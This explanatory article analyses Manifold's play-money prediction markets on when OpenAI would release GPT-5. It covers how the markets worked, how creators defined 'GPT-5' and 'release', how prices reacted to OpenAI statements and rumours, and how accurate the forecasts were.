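# Manifold's prediction markets on the release date of GPT-5

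## The markets and how they worked

From 2023 to August 2025, users of Manifold, a play-money online prediction market, bet on when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would release GPT-5. The model was the expected successor to GPT-4, which OpenAI had launched in March 2023. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the release on 7 August 2025, when the model began to reach both free and paying ChatGPT users. By then, many earlier deadlines had passed, and the markets on them had resolved NO. One user had set a deadline at the start of every month from February 2024, and nineteen of those dates fell before the launch.

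Manifold users were already betting on GPT-5 six weeks after GPT-4 came out. *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, singled out a Manifold forecast about GPT-5 as the month's most interesting.

### How Manifold works

Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded Manifold in December 2021. Anyone with an account can write a question and open a market on it. Users trade in mana (Ṁ), a play currency. Manifold gives each new user Ṁ1,000 and sells more, but does not convert mana back into cash.

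In a yes/no market, traders buy YES or NO shares. When the market resolves, each winning share pays Ṁ1 and each losing share pays nothing, so the price of a YES share can be read as a probability. At a price of 75%, a YES share costs about Ṁ0.75 and a NO share about Ṁ0.25. A trader who thinks the true chance is lower than 75% expects to profit by buying NO, which pushes the YES price down.

Manifold fills new bets first from limit orders, which are other traders' standing offers to buy at a stated probability. Any remainder goes to an automated market maker, a program that always sells YES and NO shares from a pool and raises the price of whichever kind people buy. Manifold adapted its program from that of Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. The simplest version keeps the product of the numbers of YES and NO shares in the pool constant.

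Suppose the pool holds 100 YES shares and 100 NO shares, so that the price is 50%, and a trader spends Ṁ50, a twentieth of a newcomer's balance, on YES. The program turns the Ṁ50 into 50 new shares of each kind, which brings the pool to 150 of each. It then gives the trader YES shares until the product of the two share counts is back at 10,000. The trader gets 83.3 YES shares, and 66.7 stay in the pool. The price equals the NO shares' fraction of the pool, which is now 150 out of 216.7, or 69%. In a pool with 15,000 of each, the same bet would move the price by less than a fifth of a percentage point. The size of the pool (the market's liquidity) therefore matters a good deal to how seriously one should take a price.

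The person who wrote the question normally resolves the market YES or NO, and the winners collect their mana. Manifold's moderators overturn a creator's ruling only in exceptional circumstances. They and the site's staff can also cancel a market, which returns everyone's mana. Each creator therefore used their own rules, rather than an official ruling, to decide whether GPT-5 had come out, and not all creators meant the same thing by "GPT-5" or "released".

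### The main markets

The simplest questions named a single date. The best known of these was VictorLJZ's "Will GPT-5 be released before 2025?", and another creator borrowed its rule on what the model had to be called. A market with the same title stood at 7% on Manifold's OpenAI topic page on 29 November 2024 and at 4% on 16 December. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024. VictorLJZ's rule allowed a model with a different name to count only if OpenAI had clearly given up on ever releasing a GPT-5. OpenAI later released GPT-5, so NO is the only resolution that fits the rule.

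A user named manipool opened a much later market, Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025), around 20 June. By 13 July it had 53 traders, Ṁ3,442 of trading volume and a price of 19%. It finished with 85 traders, Ṁ7.7k of volume and a pool of only Ṁ100. Creators resolve these markets by hand, and this one ended in a typical way. After the deadline passed, a trader asked manipool to resolve the market, and it resolved NO on 2 August, five days before GPT-5 launched.

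Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listing for a user named Hans Peter includes a market on whether GPT-5 would come out on 6 June, which drew 102 traders and finished at 1%. Another user, Donald, asked whether it would come out by 8 August 2025. GPT-5 was released a day before that deadline, and the market finished at 100% with 144 traders, according to Accrue.

Two creators built a deadline series, a set of questions with the same rules and successive dates. RemNi wrote a separate yes/no market for each month, and by April 2025 the series covered 25 deadlines, from February 2024 to February 2026. Splitting the question this way left each market small. *Will GPT-5 be released before Apr 2024?* had 32 traders and Ṁ12k of volume over its life, and its most successful trader made Ṁ115. On 13 April 2025, *Will GPT-5 be released before Oct 2025?* had 19 traders and a volume of Ṁ1,538.

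ManifoldAI instead put all the dates into one market, *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*, which grew far larger. On 20 September 2024 it had 354 traders and Ṁ93k of volume. By 12 July 2025 it had 599 traders, Ṁ270k of volume and Ṁ15k of liquidity. Each option was a deadline, such as "Before August 2025". Under the rules, an option resolves NO if its month arrives without a release, and once the release happens every remaining option resolves YES. The creator added later deadlines over time. In September 2024 the last option was "Before March 2025"; by the following July the options ran from August 2025 to the end of the year.

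Some markets instead had traders bet on the month of release. ManifoldAI's companion market, *In what month will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*, had options running from "May or June 2024" to "January 2025 or later". LCBOB's *When will GPT 5 be released?* had 18 options, the last of them "Later than March 2026", and had 38 traders and Ṁ12k of volume on 11 April 2025. Only one option can win in a market like this, so the prices have to add up to about 100%. Prices in a deadline series do not, because a launch in August 2025 makes "before September", "before October" and every later option true at once.

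### Reading a deadline series

On 12 July 2025, less than four weeks before the launch, the prices in ManifoldAI's series were 24% for a release before August, 75% before September, 85% before October, 87% before November, 89% before December and 92% before 2026.

It is easy to misread the 75% as the chance of a launch in August. It is the chance of a launch at any time up to the end of August, and it includes the 24% that traders gave to the rest of July. The chance for August alone is the difference between the two prices:

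P(launch in August) = P(before September) − P(before August) = 75% − 24% = 51%.

The same subtraction gives 10% for September, 2% each for October and November, and 3% for December. The remaining 8% is the chance that 2025 would end without GPT-5. So traders thought August slightly more likely than all the other possibilities combined.

A series also gives a single best-guess date, the implied median, by which the chance of a launch reaches 50%. Here the price passes 50% between the start and end of August. If the 51% chance of an August launch is spread evenly over the month, the implied median is around 16 August, nine days after the actual launch.

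The prices also imply how they should move as time passes without news. If July ends with no launch and no news, the 24% chance of a July release drops to zero, and the remaining 76% scales up to 100%. August's share becomes 51/76, or 67%, so the price of "before September" should fall from 75% to 67%.

A release by a later deadline is always at least as likely as a release by an earlier one, and in principle arbitrage keeps the prices in a series consistent with this. If "before September" sold at 60% while "before August" sold at 65%, a trader could buy YES on September for Ṁ0.60 and NO on August for Ṁ0.35. The two shares would cost Ṁ0.95 together, and at least one would pay Ṁ1 whatever OpenAI did.

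### RemNi's series and the count of NOs

RemNi's series covers the longest period. The prices below come from Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?*, which listed the whole series on 13 April 2025. Each deadline is the first day of the month.

| Release before | Price, 13 April 2025 | Implied chance for the month just before the deadline | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 to Apr 2025 (15 markets) | settled | – | NO | shown by Manifold |
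| May 2025 | 1% | 1% (rest of April) | NO | launch date |
| Jun 2025 | 10% | 9% | NO | launch date |
| Jul 2025 | 31% | 21% | NO | launch date |
| Aug 2025 | 46% | 15% | NO | launch date |
| Sep 2025 | 70% | 24% | YES | launch date |
| Oct 2025 | 84% | 14% | YES | launch date |
| Nov 2025 | 90% | 6% | YES | launch date |
| Dec 2025 | 91% | 1% | YES | launch date |
| Jan 2026 | 91% | 0% | YES | launch date |
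| Feb 2026 | 95% | 4% | YES | launch date |

The figures in the third column are rough. They come from subtracting one rounded price from another in markets with a few dozen traders, who would earn next to nothing by correcting a price by a point or two. The column puts the chance of a launch in December 2025 at zero and makes one in January 2026 four times as likely as one in November, which presumably nobody believed.

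LCBOB's market gives a stronger reason for caution. On 11 April 2025, two days before the prices in the table, it stood at 29% for May and 19% for June. Its prices for every month to the end of June added up to about 57%, while RemNi's series put a release before July at 31%. The two markets' rules differed a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 26 points. A more likely reason is that traders neglected LCBOB's market, where the five months from November 2024 to March 2025 still had a combined probability of nearly 3% after they had ended. About a month earlier, one trader had also placed a Ṁ300 order on May at 60%, which may have helped keep that month's price up. Prices were closer together in July, when ManifoldAI's series stood at 24% for a launch by the end of the month and manipool's market, a day later, stood at 19%.

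Fifteen of RemNi's 25 markets were already marked NO in April 2025. The outcomes of the other ten follow from the launch date. GPT-5 was released after 1 August and before 1 September, which means NO for the next four deadlines and YES for the last six, for a total of nineteen NOs.

Other creators' deadlines add to the NO resolutions. Manifold recorded manipool's market as resolved NO, and its OpenAI page in December 2024 showed the same result for a "Before June 2024" option, almost certainly one of ManifoldAI's. The launch date and the rules imply NO for VictorLJZ's market and for seven more of ManifoldAI's options, the six from October 2024 to March 2025 and the one for August 2025. In total, at least 29 deadlines resolved NO, 17 of them as shown on Manifold and 12 by inference. A single launch date settled all of them, and many stood at only a few percent when they expired, so they are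 not 29 separate forecasting failures.

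## What counted as "GPT-5" and as a "release"

The creators of these markets could not be sure that OpenAI would call the model GPT-5. In March 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of releasing other things before a GPT-5-like model "called that, or not called that" (Nolan, *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5*, 2025). Several creators therefore wrote rules for a GPT-5 under another name.

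### Which model was GPT-5

VictorLJZ would count a model with another name only if OpenAI had clearly abandoned the name GPT-5, and ruled out any other model whose name followed the GPT-N pattern, such as GPT-4.5. LCBOB's month-by-month market on Manifold used the same rule. The rule's weakness is that it depends on what OpenAI does later. If OpenAI had released a flagship called simply "Orion", a market creator would have had to guess whether the company would ever use the name GPT-5, and the guess could have turned out wrong a year later.

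In *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model*, ManifoldAI counted a model with another name only if Altman or OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had expected to be called GPT-5. A creator can apply this rule on the day of a launch, but it gives OpenAI a lot of control over how the market resolves. OpenAI would have had little reason to announce that a disappointing model was the one people had been waiting for.

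Polymarket, where people bet real money, had a looser rule. Its market on a release by the end of 2024 drew 2,783 traders and $733,000 of volume, according to Struct, a site that displays Polymarket's trading data. A product counted if its name was explicitly GPT-5, or if people recognised it as GPT-4's successor in the way that GPT-4 had succeeded GPT-3. GPT-4.5 and similar products did not count. According to Orrery, another site that tracks Polymarket's markets, Polymarket added for a later deadline, in May 2025, that "ChatGPT-5o" would count. The rule required a judgment about whether the new model was a big enough step, and listed OpenAI's official information and credible reporting as evidence, but did not define how big a step was enough.

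The forecasting platform INFER, now the RAND Forecasting Initiative, used the idea of a successor before Polymarket did. In May 2023 it opened a question on whether GPT-5 would come out that year. *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023) required a model with another name to be a successor to GPT-4, not an update such as GPT-4.5. One creator on Manifold planned to settle any reasonable doubt by polling the site's users.

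RemNi's rules had no provision for another name, so RemNi's prices included some risk that OpenAI would release the right model under the wrong name. Other Manifold markets give a rough idea of how large traders thought this risk was. In January 2025, Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a model with a name containing the string "GPT-4b* listed one market at 14% on OpenAI changing its naming scheme with GPT-4's successor, and another at 87% on OpenAI releasing a language model called GPT-5 this decade. The second price is close to the 86% chance of no new scheme implied by the first. If those prices were right, even a very distant deadline in a series like RemNi's should not have sold for much more than 87%. They may have been wrong, since a third market on the list was at only 32% on OpenAI's fifth major model having "GPT-5" in its name for developers.

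By July 2025, the chance of a new naming scheme had fallen to 4% in Manifold's market *When will OpenAI release its first model with "X" in the name?* Altman had announced in February that OpenAI would release GPT-5 under that name, which removed most of the doubt.

### When a model was released

RemNi gave Manifold's most detailed definition of a release. GPT-5 had to be free for anyone, or open to any consumer willing to pay, in at least four of nine countries: the USA, the UK, France, Japan, India, Canada, Australia, Germany and Italy. The release had to include the largest GPT-5 model, though a text-only version was enough. If a shortage of computing power meant that OpenAI was still restricting access at the deadline, the market would resolve YES only if most accounts that had been paying for OpenAI's premium offer a week earlier could use the model.

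ManifoldAI required a broad, official release, either free or at a reasonable cost, and gave ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's $20-a-month subscription, as an example. A test release would not count, such as the "GPT2" chatbots that appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, before the launch of GPT-4o. Neither would a preview through Microsoft's cloud service Azure, as had happened with GPT-4. By contrast, INFER said in reply to a question that a GPT-5 from Microsoft would count, because Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and a major investor.

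Polymarket accepted an open beta or an open rolling waitlist, but not a closed beta or private access. If most of OpenAI's paying customers were still on such a waitlist, Polymarket's market could resolve YES, while RemNi's rule would mean NO.

In July 2025 the trader yetforever asked manipool how the "before July 31" market would resolve if OpenAI announced GPT-5 by the end of the month but had not begun to roll it out. In reply, manipool said the public had to be able to use the product. Polymarket had a separate market on the announcement. Orrery's *GPT-5 announced in Q4 2024?* could resolve YES on an official statement that OpenAI had completed GPT-5, but not on an interview with Altman. It resolved NO.

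The distinction between announcement and public access made no difference in the end. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where users submit predictions instead of trading, H559 (2023) asked *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* and lbiii (2024) asked *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* Both questions resolved to 17:00 on 7 August 2025.

Time zones did not matter either, because GPT-5 came out a week after one monthly deadline and more than three weeks before the next. Creators chose different ones. RemNi used "anywhere on Earth" time, which puts a summer deadline five hours later than the Pacific Time ManifoldAI used for *In what month will OpenAI broadly release the model*.

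### Applying the rules

The table applies the three identity rules to four real models and one hypothetical launch. It does not cover whether each model was available widely enough.

| Model | VictorLJZ | ManifoldAI | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | No, GPT-5 still expected | No, OpenAI did not call it the expected model | No, an update to GPT-4 |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | No, GPT-5 still expected | No, OpenAI did not call it the expected model | Arguable, but traders priced it as NO |
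| GPT-4.5, or Orion (February 2025) | No, the rule excludes it by name | No, OpenAI promised a separate GPT-5 | No, the rule excludes it by name |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Yes, by name | Yes, by name | Yes, by name |
| Imaginary: a flagship called "Orion", with no GPT-5 to follow | Yes | Only if OpenAI said it was the expected model | Yes, if people saw it as a full successor |

OpenAI's o1-preview was the hardest to classify of the models that came before GPT-5. It was the first of the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and its name did not follow the GPT-N pattern. A trader in ManifoldAI's market asked, "Does o1-preview count?" The same trader had just sold Ṁ62 of NO shares on a release before February 2025, which reduced their potential loss if o1-preview did count.

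ManifoldAI had not replied by 20 September 2024, but prices suggested fairly clearly that traders did not expect o1-preview to count as GPT-5. OpenAI had already released o1-preview, so a ruling that it counted would have resolved every remaining option to YES. Yet traders put "Before October 2024" at 2%, which also covered the chance of a surprise GPT-5 launch in the last ten days of September. The market was still open on Manifold the following July. Polymarket's rule was more open to interpretation, because someone could have called o1 a leap comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Even so, YES shares in its 2024 market sold for a fraction of a cent in the last trades that Struct lists.

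In ChatGPT, GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router, a program that sent each request to one of the two. Smaller "mini" versions took over when users reached their usage limits. OpenAI also offered GPT-5 pro, which used more computation on each answer, but only to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan.

None of this put a YES resolution in doubt under the identity rules, because the name was enough. RemNi's exclusion of smaller versions could have caused an argument, because most users did not get GPT-5 pro. But OpenAI described GPT-5 pro as a variant that thinks for longer, and did not say it was a larger model. Even if RemNi had treated it as the largest version, any consumer willing to pay $200 could use it, which is what the main part of the rule required. The launch was also gradual. Enterprise and Edu customers had to wait until the following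 week, and some free users waited a few days for full reasoning. These delays could have mattered only in a market with a deadline within days of the launch.

### What traders asked

Most of the questions that traders asked creators were hypothetical. The exceptions included one about o1-preview, which already existed, and yetforever's, which came less than a month before the launch, when an early announcement was a real possibility. A trader named jim asked ManifoldAI whether a "GPT-4z" no smarter than the original GPT-4 would count. ManifoldAI offered to bet against that happening, and jim was satisfied after rereading the criteria. Around December 2024, ProjectVictory asked LCBOB about a model called "GPT-Orion", and LCBOB adopted VictorLJZ's rule at that point. In Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released incrementally as GPT4.x for different checkpoints*, someone asked about a "GPT-5-Alpha"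 and a "GPT-5-Beta", and about versions that only safety evaluators could use.

A trader in ManifoldAI's market objected that OpenAI does not "release" its models at all, since it keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and only lets people use them through its service. ManifoldAI's rule depended only on access.

A more serious disagreement arose in Manifold's *Will we find out by 2026 that OpenAI abandoned an attempt*, a market on whether OpenAI had secretly given up on an earlier GPT-5. Its creator, SaviorofPlant, wrote that people had commonly believed GPT-5's training began in 2023. RemNi doubted that anyone but "Twitter AI hype accounts" had believed this, and SaviorofPlant cited Manifold's own release-date prices as evidence. Another trader asked how anyone would know that an abandoned training run had been for GPT-5, since the model might never have been named.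 SaviorofPlant answered that "GPT-5" meant a scaled-up version of GPT-4, whatever its codename.

That technical definition fits GPT-4.5 much better than GPT-5. OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model yet, and outside experts guessed it had up to 4 or 5 trillion parameters, compared with up to 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If the release-date markets had used the same definition, their creators would have had good reason to count GPT-4.5 as GPT-5.

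### If OpenAI had called Orion GPT-5

There is decent evidence that OpenAI originally meant Orion to be GPT-5. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the Wall Street Journal treated the two in December 2024 as a single project that was late and over budget. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* that, according to two former OpenAI employees, Orion was intended to be GPT-5 but never improved enough across the board. The Information, a technology news site, later reported much the same.

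On 12 February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 would be a later system combining the GPT and reasoning models. Under ManifoldAI's rule, only OpenAI or Altman could identify the expected model, so his announcement outweighed anything former employees said.

If OpenAI had released Orion as GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.5 on 27 February, two days before the "before March 2025" deadline, every identity rule would have given YES, and the outcome would have depended on who had access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described the launch as a "research preview" for Pro users and developers. According to NBC New York, Altman wrote that OpenAI had wanted to include Plus subscribers from the start but was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models. All Plus users had access by 5 March, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's largest model GPT-4.5 is now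 available for ChatGPT Plus* (2025).

RemNi's "before March" market would probably still have resolved NO. A shortage of chips is the kind of restriction RemNi had planned for, and most of OpenAI's paying accounts were presumably on the $20 plan and still waiting when the deadline passed. However, anyone willing to pay $200 a month could use the model, which seems to meet the main condition. ManifoldAI's option would probably have resolved NO as well, since $200 a month is ten times ManifoldAI's example of a reasonable price. Traders holding YES could have made a case in either market, and the creator would have had to decide. LCBOB's rules covered only the name, so LCBOB would have had to choose between February and March with no guidance on access. Polymarket set no limit on price, so a paid plan open to the public would have had a good claim to YES on the first day.

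If OpenAI had called Orion GPT-5, RemNi's markets for April, May, June, July and August 2025 would all have resolved YES, because Plus users had access from 5 March. The series would have ended with fourteen NOs instead of nineteen, since the other fourteen deadlines had passed before Orion reached most paying users. VictorLJZ's "before 2025" market would still have resolved NO, because Orion came out 58 days too late.

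## How prices moved with statements, rumours and time

The longest price record is for a GPT-5 release before 2025. Manifold traders put the chance at 62% in December 2023 and 68% in late May 2024. On 28 May it fell to 50%, after OpenAI announced that it had "recently begun" training its next major model. It was 23% by 20 September and between 2% and 4% by mid-December. The announcement very likely caused the drop in May. Most of the later decline could have happened without any news, because each day without a launch left less time before the deadline.

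### Rumours and denials in 2023

Rumours about GPT-5 began within two weeks of GPT-4's launch. On 27 March 2023 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote on Twitter that GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). According to Digital Trends' *GPT-5*, some people then predicted an announcement before the end of 2023.

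In mid-April, Altman said at an MIT event that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* links a drop in Manifold's forecast to this remark, and adds that forecasters apparently did not expect a very long break. Their reading was reasonable because, although the remark made it harder to believe that training would end in December, "some time" could have meant a few months.

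In November 2023 Altman told the Financial Times that OpenAI was working on GPT-5, but he did not say that training had started. A month later Manifold traders put the chance of a release before 2025 at 62%, and the median forecast on Metaculus was for an announcement in September 2024. Both groups expected OpenAI to move faster than it had with GPT-4, which came out almost 34 months after GPT-3. Another gap of that length would have put GPT-5 at the very end of 2025.

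### The report of a summer launch

In an interview posted on 18 March 2024, which Manifold quoted on its page of GPT-5 markets, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman when GPT-5 was coming out. Altman said he didn't know. Fridman told him to blink twice if it was that year, and Altman replied that OpenAI would release "an amazing new model this year" but that he didn't know what the company would call it. Traders could take this as a hint about GPT-5, though it fitted GPT-4o and o1-preview just as well, which OpenAI released in the following six months.

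The same month, Business Insider cited two people familiar with OpenAI in reporting that the company was on track to release GPT-5 in the middle of the year, probably in summer. A chief executive who had seen a demonstration called the model "materially better". But according to one source, OpenAI was still training it and would then have to test its safety, with no fixed date for finishing.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI release GPT-5 this summer (2024) as BusinessInsider claims?* (2024), which a user named elf created in response to the article, drew 220 traders and Ṁ58k of volume. It was partly about whether Business Insider had been right. Elf said that a launch in May would count as YES, but one as early as April would count as NO because April was not "mid-year".

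One trader bought Ṁ10 of NO shares, writing that they trusted the article but that a delay seemed "totally possible". Another placed an order to buy YES at 30%. The order did not fill immediately, so the price was presumably above 30%. The market resolved NO on 1 September.

None of these prices was recorded just before or after the article, so its effect on traders is unknown. The article may have helped keep the chance of a 2024 release high through the spring.

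### The drop in May 2024

OpenAI announced on 28 May that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". SaviorofPlant opened the market on whether OpenAI would abandon GPT-5 the same day, and wrote on Manifold that the market for a release that year had fallen from 68% to 50% on the news.

The announcement mattered because the likely release date depended on when training began. SaviorofPlant cited an earlier price of 30% for a release in May 2024, which would have made little sense unless traders thought training had started in 2023. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months between the end of its training and its release. If GPT-5 had only just entered training in May, OpenAI would have had to finish training and testing it within seven months to meet the deadline.

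Traders still left the chance at 50%, which looks high in hindsight. But OpenAI had not said that the "next frontier model" was GPT-5, or what it meant by "recently". OpenAI could also have needed less time for testing than it had with GPT-4. RemNi suggested that GPT-4o had broadly the same architecture as GPT-5, and that OpenAI had used the smaller model to gain confidence before the big training run.

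The announcement also said that OpenAI was setting up a committee, with Altman as one of its four directors, to make what a Business Insider summary on Manifold called "critical safety and security decisions". Some traders may have seen this as another possible source of delay. The price alone doesn't show how much effect each piece of news had.

SaviorofPlant is the only source for the drop, but recorded it that day, when any other user could have checked the price, and RemNi did not dispute the numbers.

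After OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a trader who had bought Ṁ750 of NO in SaviorofPlant's market argued that GPT-4.5 was already being trained in 2023 and that the early rumours were probably about it. If so, the traders behind the 68% were right that OpenAI was training a large successor to GPT-4, but wrong about how quickly it would come out and what OpenAI would call it.

Manifold's market on the launch date of GPT-4 had reacted similarly to a company statement. According to *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, an article by a Manifold employee, the price jumped when Andreas Braun, chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, said on 9 March 2023 that the release was imminent. GPT-4 launched five days later. In both cases the speaker was in a position to know, and the statement bore directly on the date.

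### How far the price would have fallen without news

To see how much of the later decline could have happened without news, suppose that GPT-5, while unreleased, had the same chance of launching each day. There were 217 days between 28 May and the end of 2024. If the chance of a launch in that time was 50%, the chance of no launch was also 50%. The chance of getting through a single day without a launch was therefore 0.5^(1/217), or 99.68%, which leaves a daily launch chance of about 0.32%.

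If nothing has launched and *d* days are left, the chance of a release before 2025 is:

P = 1 − 0.5^(d/217)

On 20 September, 102 days remained, so the formula gives 1 − 0.5^(102/217) = 1 − 0.72 = 28%. The table compares this calculation with Manifold's prices. It also includes a version that starts from 68%, as if OpenAI had made no announcement in May.

| Date in 2024 | Days left | Constant rate, starting at 50% | Constant rate, starting at 68% | Prices on Manifold |
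|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 217 | 50% | 68% | 68%, then 50% |
| 20 September | 102 | 28% | 41% | 23% |
| 29 November | 32 | 10% | 15% | 7% and 11% |
| 15 December | 16 | 5% | 8% | 2% and 3% |
| 16 December | 15 | 5% | 8% | 4% and 3% |

The September price comes from ManifoldAI's series. Where there are two prices, the first is from the market "Will GPT-5 be released before 2025?" and the second is from a deadline series that was almost certainly ManifoldAI's.

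Starting from 50%, the formula comes within about five percentage points of every later price. So a trader who read no news after 28 May and lowered their estimate only because time was passing would have stayed close to the market price.

The drop on 28 May was far too large to be explained by time passing without a launch. At a constant release rate, one day without a launch should lower a price of 68% by about 0.2 points, and the price would take 85 days to fall to 50%.

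The agreement in November and December is weaker evidence than it looks, because all estimates have to approach zero as the deadline nears, whatever people believed in May. The two versions of the calculation differ by 14 points in September, but by only 5 or 6 by 29 November and about 3 in mid-December. The September price is therefore the most useful of the later ones, but it is a single price from a market that may not be the one SaviorofPlant was describing.

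Small gaps between the calculation and the prices probably mean little. On 29 November, two Manifold markets on nearly the same question stood at 7% and 11%. The "before 2025" market was at 2% on 15 December and 4% a day later, while the price in the deadline series did not change.

Sometimes a price moved because a trader needed mana. In the summer of 2024, one trader in ManifoldAI's month-by-month market sold Ṁ1,609 of NO shares on a July release, which pushed July's price up. The trader said they needed the mana for other bets and invited others to take the "free mana" by correcting the price. They then said they were putting their "life savings" on Slovenia to beat Portugal at football that day. Another user thanked them and bought Ṁ1,000 of NO.

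A constant release rate does not fit the months before the announcement well. It would have lowered the price from 62% in December 2023 to a little over 40% by late May, but the price rose to 68%. Traders may have become more optimistic, perhaps because of the Business Insider report or Altman's interview. Or they may never have expected a launch in the winter or early spring, in which case a few months without one gave them little reason to change their minds.

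### Why later deadlines fell further

The other deadlines in ManifoldAI's series allow a better test because they show when traders expected the launch. On 20 September the prices were 2% for a release before October, 5% before November, 16% before December, 23% before January, 43% before February and 62% before March. These prices imply a 3% chance of a launch in October and a 33% chance of one in February, in each case if GPT-5 had not been released before the month began, so traders clearly did not believe in a constant release rate.

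November 2024 had an 11% chance, compared with 3% for October and 7% for December. At some point a trader in the month-by-month market had asked why November was so much higher than everything else, and whether an event was planned. Nobody answered. Another trader had guessed late 2024 because Google and Anthropic seemed to have new models on the way.

Rescaling the September prices, as in the July 2025 example, updates them for silence without assuming a constant rate. By the end of November the 16% chance of a launch before December had gone, so for the February deadline:

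P(before February, given no launch by December) = (43% − 16%) / (100% − 16%) = 32%.

| Release before | Price, 20 September 2024 | Expected by the end of November if there was no launch and no news | Price, 29 November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 23% | 8% | 11% |
| February 2025 | 43% | 32% | 21% |
| March 2025 | 62% | 55% | 28% |

Silence is enough to explain the fall for the January deadline, but it explains only 7 of the 34 points for the March deadline. Traders must have become more pessimistic during the autumn about a release in early 2025. Most of this change didn't show in the "before 2025" price because so little of 2024 was left.

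The best-known news of the autumn came on 24 October 2024, when The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model code-named Orion by December. An OpenAI spokesperson then told The Verge that the company would not release Orion that year, but would release "a lot of other great technology". According to Digital Trends, The Verge had also reported that Orion would go first to selected partner companies and not to ChatGPT users. Such a launch would not have counted as a broad release under ManifoldAI's rules, so even traders who believed the report had limited reason to buy YES on a 2024 deadline.

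OpenAI's denial covered only the rest of 2024, so it doesn't directly explain why the March price fell so far. Reports of delays and unexpected costs are a more likely explanation. Nolan recounts that several appeared late in 2024 and started a debate about whether making models bigger had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Altman publicly dismissed claims that progress had stalled. There are no prices from immediately before and after any of these reports, so their individual effects can't be measured.

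In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, indicated that the next-generation model was about a year and a half away, according to Digital Trends. That pointed to a release around the end of 2025, but three months later traders still thought a launch before March 2025 was more likely than not.

The March price kept falling in December, from 28% to 15% by the middle of the month. Two weeks of silence alone would have lowered it only to about 23%. During those weeks OpenAI was running "12 Days of OpenAI", a series of daily product announcements that included its video generator Sora. So many launches without GPT-5 may have discouraged traders more than two quiet weeks would have.

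Metaculus forecasters also moved their dates back, but by less than the time that had passed. On 22 December 2024 the median answer to H559's question about the announcement was 5 July 2025, about ten months later than the September 2024 median of a year before. If forecasters had assumed the same constant release rate throughout, the median would have moved back by twelve months. They thought GPT-5 was about nine months away at the end of 2023, and between six and seven months away at the end of 2024.

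### From the roadmap to the launch

Altman announced the plan for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on 12 February 2025 and said in a reply that they were "weeks/months" away, as Nolan reports. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later and GPT-5 after 176 days. His answer was accurate for both models but too vague to help anyone choose between a May deadline and an August one. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Altman's post an attempt to put a positive spin on "what looks like a major retreat".

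In early April, Altman announced that OpenAI had changed its plan and would first release two more reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 to follow in a few months. This should have lowered the chance of a launch in May. May stood at 29% in LCBOB's Manifold market on 11 April, but it is unclear whether the price had fallen, because the trader's order at 60% about a month earlier may have been well above the market price.

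By 17 April, a series that was almost certainly ManifoldAI's gave a 6% chance of a launch before June, 17% before July and 51% before August, which implied a 34% chance for July alone. Three days earlier, RemNi's series had July at 15% and August at 24%. The two groups of traders had access to the same public statements but disagreed about which summer month to expect.

ManifoldAI's price for a launch before August then fell from 51% to 24% by 12 July. Whether this fall shows that traders had become more or less optimistic depends on what they had expected in April. If they had assumed a constant release rate, the weeks without a launch would have lowered the price to 12%, so 24% would mean that they had become more optimistic. But the April prices implied that most of the chance of a launch before August fell in July. Updating those prices for the weeks without a launch gives about 30%,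 which would make 24% a sign of slight pessimism. Without prices from May and June, there is no good way to decide between these two readings.

On 24 July, The Verge and Axios reported that OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5 in early August. By 12 July, traders in ManifoldAI's market had already priced August as the most likely release month.

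## What the record shows about forecasting release dates

In December 2023, Manifold traders put the chance of a GPT-5 release before 2025 at 62%. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO, so lower is better. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 in 2024, so the forecast scores 0.62² = 0.38. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The market's price of 68% in late May 2024 scores worse than both, at 0.46.

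By this measure, the traders did worse than someone with no opinion would have. But the record contains far fewer separate tests of their judgment than it does markets.

### One launch, many deadlines

On 20 September 2024, ManifoldAI's series on Manifold had six options, priced from 2% for a release before October to 62% for one before March 2025. All six deadlines passed without a release. The average Brier score is 0.11, which is low only because it includes early deadlines that hardly anyone expected OpenAI to meet. The last two options, at 43% and 62%, average 0.28.

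If the six deadlines had been independent events, the chance of six NOs would have been the product of the separate chances of NO:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.84 × 0.77 × 0.57 × 0.38 = 13%.

But a model that hasn't come out by March can't have come out by any earlier date. At those prices, the chance of six NOs was therefore the chance of no launch before March, 38%. The same reasoning applies to RemNi's nineteen NOs.

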